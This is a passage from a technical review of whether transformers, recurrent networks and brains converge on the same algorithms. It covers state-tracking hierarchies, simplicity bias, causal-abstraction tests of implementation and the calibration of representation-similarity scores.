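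Merrill and colleagues removed the limit with a small change to S4. When they let each input determine the whole linear update, one layer of the modified S4 learned all three tasks. They also proved that adding a nonlinear rule inside the update would remove the limit. The limit therefore depends on the operation that the network can perform in one step, which the label "recurrent" is too broad to specify.

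The most detailed recent map is *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). It sorts tasks by how a computer program would change its variables. Each level also includes the tasks above it in the table:

| Hardest kind of change | Example | A design that can handle every task at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a value once | let x = 4 | Transformer with fixed numerical precision |
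| Overwriting a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Gated DeltaNet with factors from 0 to 1 |
| Updating a value from itself | x = x + 5 | Idealised transformer whose precision grows with the input |
| Swapping among five or more variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | Gated DeltaNet with factors from −1 to 1 |

Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent layer with linear updates, each of which multiplies part of its memory by a factor. If the factor can be −1, each 1 in a string of digits can reverse the sign of a stored number, and the final sign gives the parity. If the factors lie between 0 and 1, a single stored number can only stay the same or shrink. An earlier proof that a network of this second kind cannot compute parity assumed exact arithmetic. The 2026 paper constructs such a network that distinguishes an even number of repeated symbols from an odd one. The network works because its stored numbers are rounded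 to multiples of 1/25, so rounding changes what the architecture can compute.

The same paper trained networks of 275 million weights on sequences of up to 256 changes and tested them on up to 64,000. Networks made of Gated DeltaNet layers generalised perfectly on every task except the swapping tasks. Transformers failed to generalise perfectly even where values never changed, although in theory they can represent a solution that works at any length. Transformers also did not fully learn the swapping tasks at the lengths used in training.

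Recurrent networks, in turn, are limited by their memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how much memory one layer needs to read a text of about 32,000 tokens, the short pieces into which language models divide text. A standard attention layer needs 512 megabytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer, which is recurrent, needs about one, however long the text is. This makes the recurrent layer efficient to run but poor at copying or recalling exact passages, which transformers do easily. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) adds that transformers can often turn a tracking problem into a retrieval problem, because they can look back over the whole input. To find the value of x, a recurrent network would carry the value forward and update it, while a transformer could search for the last place where x was assigned a value. Both would give the same answer, but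 their intermediate states would depend on one another in different ways.

The difference affects ordinary training too. Merrill, Li and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a seven-billion-weight language model with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept the rest of the design and training largely the same. The hybrid matched the original model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. The change in architecture therefore let the model learn faster from similar data, but this does not show that the hybrid learned a different algorithm.

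### What an architecture makes easy to learn

The results on circuits concern what a network can compute with well-chosen weights. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure of how hard tasks are for transformers to learn in practice. It builds on RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer layer can do, such as selecting earlier positions or changing every position separately. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The paper's version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but not easily learn, including most arithmetic on positions.

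Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably handle inputs longer than those in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only at the training lengths. The conjecture fitted the seven tasks in their main experiments. Transformers generalised well on counting, finding the most frequent symbol, copying symbols that were all different, and sorting. They generalised poorly on addition, parity and copying with repeated symbols, for which the researchers could find no simple program. On parity, the models did no better than chance when the input was five or more symbols longer than in training.

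Zhou and colleagues also changed the format of some tasks to test whether the results would change as predicted. For parity, they had the model write down the running parity after each 1 in the string. Each written symbol then takes only one update, which a short program can do, and most models trained on strings of more than 35 digits could handle strings of 50. But for finding the most frequent symbol, intermediate steps that look natural to a person would need a longer RASP-L program than the answer alone, and adding them made the model worse. A general rule that smaller steps are simpler would have predicted an improvement.

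This is good evidence that a measure of simplicity has to fit the architecture to predict what a network learns, but weaker evidence about the algorithms inside the network. Zhou and colleagues say their conjecture is about behaviour, and they do not claim that a trained transformer's weights resemble the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, since a large network starts out mixing many computations at random and may not find the right one. Later work supports the conjecture in a more restricted form. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) relies on a proof that, under an idealised model of training, a transformer generalises to longer inputs if a program for the task exists in C-RASP, a related language.

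Changing the architecture changes which programs are short. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lets a network repeat the same block of layers, with more repetitions for harder inputs. Parity then has a simple program that repeats one step as often as necessary, and the looped networks generalised to longer inputs better than the baselines.

RASP-L compares programs, but the simplicity bias that supporters of convergence appeal to is often a preference for simple functions, such as those whose output changes smoothly with the input. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, traced part of this preference to particular components. They gave networks random weights and, without any training, recorded their outputs on a regular grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways:

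- the frequencies of the waves that add up to it
- the order of the polynomials that add up to it
- how far a standard compression method could shrink it

Networks with ReLU units produced simple patterns at every depth and weight size. With tanh or sine units, the patterns became much more complex as depth and weights increased. The patterns became simpler with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and with layer normalisation, which rescales activity. Multiplying activities together, as attention does, made the patterns more complex. Adding units to a layer had no effect. A network's complexity before training was strongly correlated with its complexity after training.

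Huh and colleagues may still be right that modern networks share a simplicity bias, because most of them use residual connections, layer normalisation and ReLU or a similar activation function. But the bias would then come partly from engineers choosing the same components, which gives no direct reason to expect a similar bias in a brain, which is constrained by how much wiring and energy its solutions need. The measures also apply only to functions, so they cannot distinguish a network that computes parity by updating a running bit from one that adds up the digits.

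Networks can also differ in how strongly they are biased toward simpler rules. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested networks on sequences in which the next symbol depended either on the last symbol or on the last three. A three-symbol rule can fit both kinds of sequence, so choosing the one-symbol rule when it suffices is a form of Occam's razor. Transformers did this reliably, but LSTMs had to be much larger to identify the right rule consistently.

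Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, changed only a transformer's nonlinear functions, a small part of its design. They replaced each function with an adjustable curve, fitted the curves to one task, then fixed them and trained new networks from scratch. On adding four-digit numbers and on nested arithmetic, the new networks learned two to three times as fast as standard transformers. Few of these gains carried over to other tasks, except between closely related ones such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many of the specialised designs did worse than a standard transformer on other tasks.

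For English text and computer code, by contrast, the improvements were small and carried over much better from one dataset to another. This makes the objection less pressing for language models than for networks trained on arithmetic puzzles, at least when the architectures are as similar as these.

### Emulation and its price

A universal machine can emulate any other by building each of the other machine's steps out of its own operations, so an algorithm that works on one architecture can also run on any universal one. Architecture can still matter because emulation adds overhead, and the amount depends heavily on how that overhead is measured.

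The added description length can be small, because one interpreter is enough for every program. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for transformers in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. In their construction, the weights act as an interpreter for a Turing machine, a simple universal computer that runs one step at a time, and the program is in a string of symbols placed before the input.

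To emulate a Turing machine, a transformer needs layers in proportion to the machine's running time and positions in proportion to its memory. The description need not get longer with the running time if all the layers share the same weights, but in an ordinary transformer each layer has its own weights, so a straightforward description grows too. Shaw and colleagues note that strict emulation can be inefficient because it doesn't use a transformer's ability to compute in parallel. To find the parity of 1,000 digits, for example, a transformer could emulate a running bit with 1,000 layers, or add up the digits in a single layer. A learner that favours shallow solutions would favour the single-layer method.

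Instead of using more layers, chatbots can take more time and write out intermediate steps. Each new symbol gives the network another pass through its layers, and the network can read back what it has written. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that, under standard assumptions, a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for any task with finitely many states, including tracking swaps of five objects. In the paper's tests, though, results varied among ten models given five documents, each describing 1,000 events in which the occupants of rooms changed places. Using reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents and five solved at most one. In the hierarchy paper's tests, recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI handled long sequences of simple assignments well, but their accuracy fell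 to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens when variables were swapped or updated from their own values.

Training can also miss a cheap solution that the architecture allows. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity in two ways, once with a standard objective and once with an objective that rewards short descriptions of the weights. For comparison, they set the weights of another transformer by hand:

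| | Description of the weights, in bits | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | not measured | 56.4% |
| Training for a short description | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Weights set by hand | 870 | 100% |

All three networks fitted the training data perfectly. The trained network's description was more than 3,000 times as long as the hand-set network's, even though training explicitly favoured short descriptions. This is evidence against the idea that learning finds the simplest solution on *any* architecture, so the simplest algorithm for an architecture is only a guess at what a trained network does.

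### Large problems

The constants in the invariance theorem still matter when problems are large, because choosing between mechanisms depends on the difference between their description lengths. This is true even though a 60-bit interpreter adds almost nothing to a mechanism that takes a million bits to describe. If the descriptions of A and B both became a million bits longer on both machines, A would still be 40 bits simpler than B on U and 30 bits more complex on V.

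The constants lose their importance when the difference in complexity between two mechanisms keeps growing. The difference can grow this way under the measure that Shaw and colleagues use, which adds the length of a mechanism's description to the number of bits needed to record the data, given the mechanism's predictions. Better predictions leave less to record. Suppose that B predicts slightly worse than A and needs an extra 0.01 bits for each observation, whichever machine runs it. On V, B's description is 30 bits shorter than A's, but after 3,000 observations the extra bits cancel that advantage. From then on, A is simpler on both machines.

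This works only if the mechanisms make different predictions. The running bit and the sum give the same parity for every string, so no number of examples can distinguish them. More data can therefore make learners on different architectures learn the same function without determining which algorithm they use.

The exception is an algorithm that works only for some inputs. A network that stores the answer for every count up to 100 will make mistakes on longer strings, and storing more answers makes its description longer. The description of the running bit stays the same however long the strings are. With long enough strings, the running bit would therefore have a shorter description than the stored table on any machine.

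If we count the steps an implementation must do in sequence, however, the architecture can matter more for larger problems. A transformer that emulates the running bit needs about 1,000 stages for 1,000 digits and about a million for a million digits. Adding up the digits still takes two stages, provided that the network can represent and test such large counts.

### No guarantee either way

The objection means that different architectures aren't guaranteed to arrive at the same solution, but they still might. If mechanism A had required 120 bits on V instead of 160, it would have been the simplest on both machines, even though it required a different number of bits on each. The strictest limits on transformers also depend on an unproved conjecture and apply to inputs of unlimited length. Real inputs are finite, and up to a fixed maximum length, a transformer with enough layers can take the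 same steps as a recurrent network.

Even a single architecture may not have one simplest solution. Among the transducers that Cifuentes studied, only the restricted kinds always have a single smallest machine for each behaviour. Without such restrictions, two learners on the same architecture could find different solutions, neither of which can be reduced further.

The architecture alone does not determine the algorithm. Liu and colleagues trained some transformers to write out each successive state and to give more weight to recent symbols. These transformers learned to update a state one step at a time, as a recurrent network does, and they kept perfect accuracy on longer strings and on strings with unusual numbers of ones.

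## What it takes for two systems to perform the same computation

A recurrent network can keep a running parity bit in its internal state, while a transformer can write out the same bit after each digit and read it back. Both go through the same sequence of parity values, but they store and update them with different operations. Whether they perform the same computation seems to depend on how much detail we include. A third position on convergence, based on cases like this one, holds that the question has no answer until someone chooses a level of description, and that different implementations can be the same computation at a coarse enough level. Two architectures could then favour different implementations and still converge at the chosen level.

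### Choosing a level

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn developed a strict standard for when two systems perform the same computation in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems that compute the same function are at least weakly equivalent. To be strongly equivalent, they must also run the same algorithm. Pylyshyn thought we could specify an algorithm only relative to a functional architecture, meaning the basic operations, memory and control that a system has before it runs any particular program. For example, some machines can retrieve an entry from memory by its name in one step, while others have to search along a tape. A program that treats retrieval as one step describes the whole algorithm on the first kind of machine, but leaves out the steps of the search on the second.

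By this standard, the recurrent network and the transformer are strongly equivalent if "flip the stored bit" counts as a basic operation for both, but not if the basic operations are recurrent updates and attention. Pylyshyn believed that the human mind has a fixed functional architecture and that experiments, such as measuring how long people take on different problems, could help reveal it. Nobody has settled which operations should count as basic when we compare a network with a brain.

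*When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2009) argues that no suitable definition of equivalence between programs exists, partly because people's judgements vary with their purposes. If that is right, we can't avoid this choice by defining an algorithm as whatever equivalent programs have in common. For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Starting with 48 and 18, it gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6. Another version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, which gives 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0. A historian may see one algorithm, because division is a quick way to subtract many times, but a programmer who needs the greatest common divisor of 1,000,000 and 1 may see two, because subtraction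 takes 999,999 steps and division takes one.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, proves that a level of description has to be fixed. If any level is allowed, two networks count as equivalent whenever they have the same function, because the coarsest description contains only an input and an output. Sun and Toneva also construct a larger network that runs both original networks side by side and averages their outputs. Each original algorithm correctly describes part of this network, so a system can have more than one algorithm.

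### Swapping an intermediate result

Once we have chosen a level, we can use causal abstraction to test whether a network runs a particular algorithm. We write the algorithm as a causal model, with a variable for each intermediate result and a rule for computing it. Then we look for a mapping from the network's states to these variables under which an intervention on the network and the corresponding intervention on the causal model have matching effects.

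The most common kind is an interchange intervention, which gives an intermediate variable the value it would have had for another input. Take an algorithm that adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first computing S = a + b and then S + c:

1. Run it on 2, 3 and 4, the base input. S is 5 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on 7, 1 and 6, the source input. S is 8 and the output is 14.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the 5 with the 8 from the source. The output is now 8 + 4 = 12.

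Another algorithm might add the last two numbers first, computing T = b + c and then a + T. It gives the same answer to every ordinary sum. But T is 7 for both of these inputs, so swapping its value between them leaves the output at 9.

Now suppose that a network does these sums with two hidden units, whose activities are p = S + 2c and q = 2S + c. Its output is (p + q)/3, which equals S + c. Copying either unit from the source run to the base run does not give 12:

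| | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (2, 3, 4) | 13 | 14 | 9 |
| Source input (7, 1, 6) | 20 | 22 | 14 |
| Base input with p from the source | 20 | 14 | 11.3 |
| Base input with q from the source | 13 | 22 | 11.7 |
| Base input with S from the source | 16 | 20 | 12 |

S is spread over both units, but we can recover it as (2q − p)/3 and c as (2p − q)/3. To swap S, we convert the base activities into S = 5 and c = 4, change S to 8, and convert back. This gives p = 16 and q = 20, and the network outputs 12, matching the algorithm's output. This works for every pair of inputs, so the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

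The network does not implement the rival algorithm under any mapping. The inputs 2, 3, 4 and 3, 2, 4 produce the same hidden activity, because the network keeps only the total of a and b. If we set T to 7 in the rival algorithm, it would output 9 for one of these inputs and 10 for the other. No change to the network's hidden units could produce both outputs from the same activity.

In a real network, researchers usually find the mapping by training it. In distributed alignment search, they look for a rotation of a layer's activity in which certain coordinates behave like the algorithm's variables. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

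Two networks perform the same computation at this level if the same algorithm is a causal abstraction of both, even if one stores S in two units and the other in 500. They might no longer match if we added variables for the carried digits to the algorithm. If we removed S and T, even networks that add the numbers in a different order would match.

### What counts as an implementation

Philosophers faced a similar problem in deciding when a physical object performs a computation. According to Geiger and colleagues, early answers required only that the object's states, and the transitions between them, map onto those of a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle showed that this condition is easy to meet. Someone could label two successive states of a warming stone "S is 5" and "the output is 9", and the stone would seem to add. But there is no part of the stone that someone could change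 to make the output 12 instead of 9.

David Chalmers responded with a stricter condition, in which the object must divide into parts that affect one another in the way the computation requires. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make this idea more exact. In their account, a system implements an algorithm if we can get from one to the other in two stages:

- **Translation.** We describe the system's state in new variables without losing any information, as when S and c replaced p and q.
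- **Grouping.** We match sets of the new variables to the variables of the algorithm, and ignore distinctions that the algorithm does not need. Interventions on the algorithm must still have the right counterparts in the system.

The main example is a psychology task in which a child sees two pairs of objects. The objects within a pair are either the same or different, and the child has to decide whether that relation matches across the two pairs. The correct answer is "yes" for a pair of squares and a pair of smiling faces, and also for two pairs that each contain different objects. An obvious algorithm judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements.

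Geiger and colleagues built a small network that implements this algorithm and can be matched to it just by grouping units. Two units compare each pair, one active when the first object's number is larger and the other when it is smaller. The units have equal activity only when the objects match, so together they represent the judgement. Trained networks are usually messier. In an earlier experiment on the same task, Geiger and others could not find suitable groups of units in a trained network, but they found the algorithm after rotating the layer's activity.

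How much an implementation claim means depends on which translations we allow. A circuit might compute the final answer directly from all four objects and also work out whether the first pair matches, without ever using that result. The final answer and the judgement about the first pair together determine the judgement about the second, so a translation can turn this circuit into the algorithm with two judgements. But changing the first judgement under this translation requires replacing the rule that computes the final answer, not just the value of an internal state.

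It seems odd to credit this circuit with the two-judgement algorithm. Geiger and colleagues reply that the translation correctly predicts the effects of interventions, and it is hard to see what more we could demand if we want to explain only one precisely specified behaviour. But we usually also want to know what a system will do with new inputs. A child with a general way to judge sameness should still succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. A translation that does not correspond to how the system works gives us little reason to expect the system to generalise like this.

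### Why unrestricted mappings prove too much

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, nearly every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that does the task. The theorem has five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
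- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers in sequence, to fit the algorithm's variables in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The theorem doesn't apply to the adding network above because its hidden layer represents 2, 3, 4 and 3, 2, 4 identically. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that, assuming exact arithmetic, transformers with random starting weights almost never lose information this way.

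The conditions show roughly why the theorem is true. If a layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough mapping can compute from it what the algorithm would output after a swap, then select a state from which the rest of the network gives that output. The network only has to produce the output, because the mapping has already computed what it should be.

Sutter and colleagues found that they could train such mappings in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a mango, and Ben gave it to". The candidate algorithm had an intermediate variable for the order of the names. They tested it on four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. Only the two largest had learned the task after training, but a flexible nonlinear mapping reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on all four before training, when their weights were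 still random. A high score was therefore not evidence that a model used the algorithm, or even that it could do the task.

However, these mappings had low accuracy when the researchers trained them on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names. This suggests that the mappings had learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable for their order.

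Simple mappings can also leave the algorithm undetermined. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical operations compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true.

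Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR in one network with two hidden layers of three units. They found 159 assignments of intermediate results to units that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then trying to interpret them. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

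Larger networks had more interpretations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting with parts of the network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful assignments found by starting with candidate algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The numbers fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several logical operations at once, but stopped falling after four operations. This partly fits the idea that more demanding tasks leave fewer possibilities, although these are counts of the ways to interpret one network, not of the different networks that can do the task.

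Finding one algorithm that fits two networks is therefore not enough to show that they work in the same way. Each network may also fit a second algorithm, and we may not yet have the evidence to decide which one to compare. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations could be acceptable if we only want to predict or control a network. That would be a reasonable aim for an engineer, but accepting several explanations would weaken the claim that two networks have learned the same solution.

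### Restricting the mapping

The most common restriction allows only linear mappings, such as rotations. A network's next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it can readily use information in linear form. A complicated nonlinear mapping may recover information that the network would need many more steps to use. In the Pythia experiments, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-weight model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

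But if we allow only linear mappings, we assume that networks store their variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in a nonlinear "onion", where a symbol's position determines the size of its vector. A linear search could miss a variable stored like this. If we allow nonlinear mappings to find it, we may also find variables the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks.

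Linear mappings can produce false positives too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra unit that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another part of the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gender unit is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". The verb unit is −1 for both, and the model writes "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. A mapping can rotate these two coordinates so that, apart from their scale, they become a sum and a difference:

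| | Gender unit | Verb unit | Sum | Gender minus verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| Source: "the woman" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Base with the sum from the source | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Swapping the sum turns the verb unit positive, and the model outputs "are". This happens because the mapping carried information from a unit that does nothing to one that controls the verb, but it makes the model appear to use the subject's gender to choose a plural verb. The mapping is no more complicated than the one that correctly found S in the adding network.

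Sutter and colleagues call such a false variable a parasite feature, and they found what appears to be one in Llama 3.1 8B. This language model adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. A plausible algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a one. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If the model uses this algorithm, replacing the 1 with the 0 should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. These swaps had strong effects with a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

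The researchers then examined the two dimensions that the mapping used. One separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other, perpendicular to it, moved the answer up or down by ten. Removing both dimensions from the model's activity reduced its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this does not prove that the model never used these dimensions. But it does show that intervening on a variable can change a model's answer even when the model hardly needs that variable to reach its ordinary answers.

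They contrasted this with a real dependence, in which the number of the subject determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". In that case, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could align with the direction that controlled the verb. Checking for this alignment, removing the supposed variable, and testing the mapping on new kinds of input all provide evidence that interchange accuracy alone does not.

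Another approach, proposed by Millhouse (2019) in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, is to choose between computational interpretations of a physical system by the simplicity of their mappings, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. This handles the warming stone well, because a mapping under which the stone adds correctly would have to contain the addition itself. It also counts against the elaborate mappings that matched random language models to an algorithm. But it would not exclude the sum and difference in the gender example, because that mapping is very short. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on a reference machine, so two people could disagree about which of two mappings is simpler if the mappings are close in length.

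*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts with a given algorithm, a network and a mapping between them, and examines which changes to the network's representation are guaranteed to preserve the match. An answer would help compare two networks whose representations differ in a known way, but only after someone has justified the original mapping.

The right restriction on mappings probably depends on the architecture, because what counts as readily available depends on which operations come next. Geiger and colleagues expect that suitable restrictions may be quite different for brains and artificial networks. If so, to show that a brain and a network share an algorithm, we would have to justify a mapping for each instead of just applying the same kind of mapping to both.

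### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All of these tests need a candidate algorithm, and for many tasks nobody has one. Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They define an interpretation as an algorithm at a fixed level of description, and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them compare whole families of implementations without finding a unique interpretation for each network.

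Their test uses parts of a network that make no difference to how it does the task. Altering these parts produces variants with, supposedly, the same interpretation. If networks A and B also share an interpretation, a variant of A should be no closer to another variant of A than to a variant of B. The test has four steps:

1. Make two variants of A and two of B.
2. Check whether one variant of A has a representation at least as close to the other variant of A as to a variant of B. Closeness means how well linear maps convert each representation into the other. Score 1 for yes and 0 for no.
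3. Do the same starting from a variant of B, and add the scores.
4. Repeat many times and calculate the average, s. The networks' congruity is 1 − |s − 1|.

If the two families are indistinguishable, networks should be closer to their own relatives in about half of the comparisons, so s and congruity are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own relatives, s is 2 and congruity is 0. For example, if the variants were closer to their own relatives in 55 per cent of the comparisons for A and 60 per cent for B, s would be 1.15 and congruity 0.85.

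Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task where they knew the answer. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote six programs for the task. Four sorted the list and then checked it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternated. The other two looked for duplicates, in one case by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list. The researchers turned each program into 100 transformers that varied in depth, width and weights, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

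Networks based on the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between networks based on different sorting programs, and only 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding networks. The 0.43 makes sense if sameness depends on the level of description, because the sorting programs share a major step but differ in what they do next. However, the variants were trained to match the causal structure of the original programs, which may have made networks with the same algorithm more alike than they would be after ordinary training.

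The test also mostly agreed with earlier studies of language models that had not received this special training. Those studies had found that GPT-2 models use one mechanism on sentences like the one about Ann and Ben, and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the reason is unclear.

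The researchers didn't have to name an algorithm for these tests, but they still had to choose a level of detail when they decided which alterations preserve a network's interpretation. If they allowed more drastic alterations, each family would contain more varied networks, and the test would compare coarser interpretations.

### How far similarity limits the possibilities

Sun and Toneva also proved upper and lower bounds on how different two interpretations can be, given how different the networks' representations are. In simplified notation:

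D ≤ r + κ₁ + κ₂ + e₁

D ≥ (r − e₂) / (L + 1)

D, the distance between the two families of implementations, is the furthest that any implementation in either family lies from the nearest one in the other. The distance between the networks' representations is r, and e₁ and e₂ are error terms. Each κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the *same* interpretation, so it is large when an interpretation leaves many details open. L measures how sharply the representation can change when the underlying mechanism changes slightly.

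As an invented example, suppose the errors are negligible and r is 0.2. If each κ is 0.1, D can be at most 0.4, so the interpretations must be nearly equivalent. If each κ is 3, the limit on D is 6.2, and identical representations would lower it only to 6. Similar representations are therefore strong evidence for a shared algorithm only if we describe the algorithm in enough detail that all its implementations are very similar.

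The lower bound concerns networks with different representations. If r is 2 and L is 1, D must be at least 1. If L is 19 instead, D is only guaranteed to be at least 0.1, because a small change in mechanism could have caused the large difference in representation. So dissimilar representations do not always mean different algorithms either.

The error terms may not be negligible in practice. One of them is small only if linear maps can closely predict the network's output from each layer, and each layer from the output. The second requirement is hard to meet because an early layer of an image network, for example, may contain the positions of many edges, which nobody could reconstruct from the label "dog". Other error terms depend on how much the networks' outputs differ, and on how well the representations preserve the parts of the mechanism that the distance measures. The theorem also assumes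 that L is finite.

Sun and Toneva measure D by considering implementations of both interpretations on the same architecture. The upper bound therefore also requires that one of the two architectures can run both networks' algorithms, with representations that meet the linear requirement. If both architectures qualify, they suggest choosing the one with the smaller κ. For a recurrent network and a transformer on short inputs, at least one architecture may well qualify. But a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot run the recurrent network's algorithm for tracking five objects through arbitrarily many swaps.

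## What similarity scores establish and what they leave open

Sun and Toneva's bounds start from the distance between two networks' representations. In practice, researchers estimate this distance with scores such as CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap, which also depend on the size of the networks and the number of inputs. Some of the measured similarity between large models therefore comes from the scores themselves. The rest may reflect representations that really are similar, but two networks can still use similar representations to compute different things.

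### Calibrating the scores

Gröger and colleagues identified two reasons why larger models look more alike by chance. Greater width raises CKA's chance level, and greater depth means more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest score will usually be well above the average even if the models have nothing in common.

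To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compare each score with the scores that the same two models get when their inputs no longer correspond:

1. Calculate the score with each picture matched to its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions and calculate the score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Any score below the threshold also becomes 0.

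With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. If the original score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the researcher also takes the highest score over all pairs after each shuffle, so the threshold accounts for choosing the highest of many scores.

Gröger and colleagues used this method to repeat Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between close neighbours showed no alignment after calibration. More capable models therefore matched more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Comparisons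 of video and text models gave similar results.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, a claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one because two networks with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but not vice versa.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and takes them into account. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences by comparing models' minimum spanning trees. A model's tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and the comparison counts the links that two models' trees share. It covers the whole set of inputs but ignores the lengths of the links.

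They also made versions of both measures that give less weight to a shared link if its length differs between the models. After putting the two models' distances on a common scale, they used the weight

w = exp(−|log(d₁ / d₂)| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths and τ sets the tolerance. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, w is about 0.91 when τ is 1, but only about 0.00007 when τ is 0.01.

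After calibration, more capable models shared more neighbours and more tree links. Both trends flattened as You and colleagues made the tolerance stricter. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances. The stricter settings reject even a 10 per cent difference, so models may still roughly agree on distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question whether the tree is a global measure. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing a longer link with that one would make the tree shorter. In their comparison of vision and language models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links, which join separate groups of inputs, matched more often than chance in at least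 93 per cent of the model pairs, but they found no clear increase in this agreement with model size. There seems to be some agreement beyond local neighbourhoods, but it is less certain that it grows as models improve.

### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also argue that the CKA trend may have disappeared because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score. The average CKA after shuffling is

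√(D₁ × D₂) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of inputs and D₁ and D₂ are the layers' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which their activity spreads. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with an effective dimension of 100 score about 0.10 by chance. If both had a dimension of 300, they would score about 0.29.

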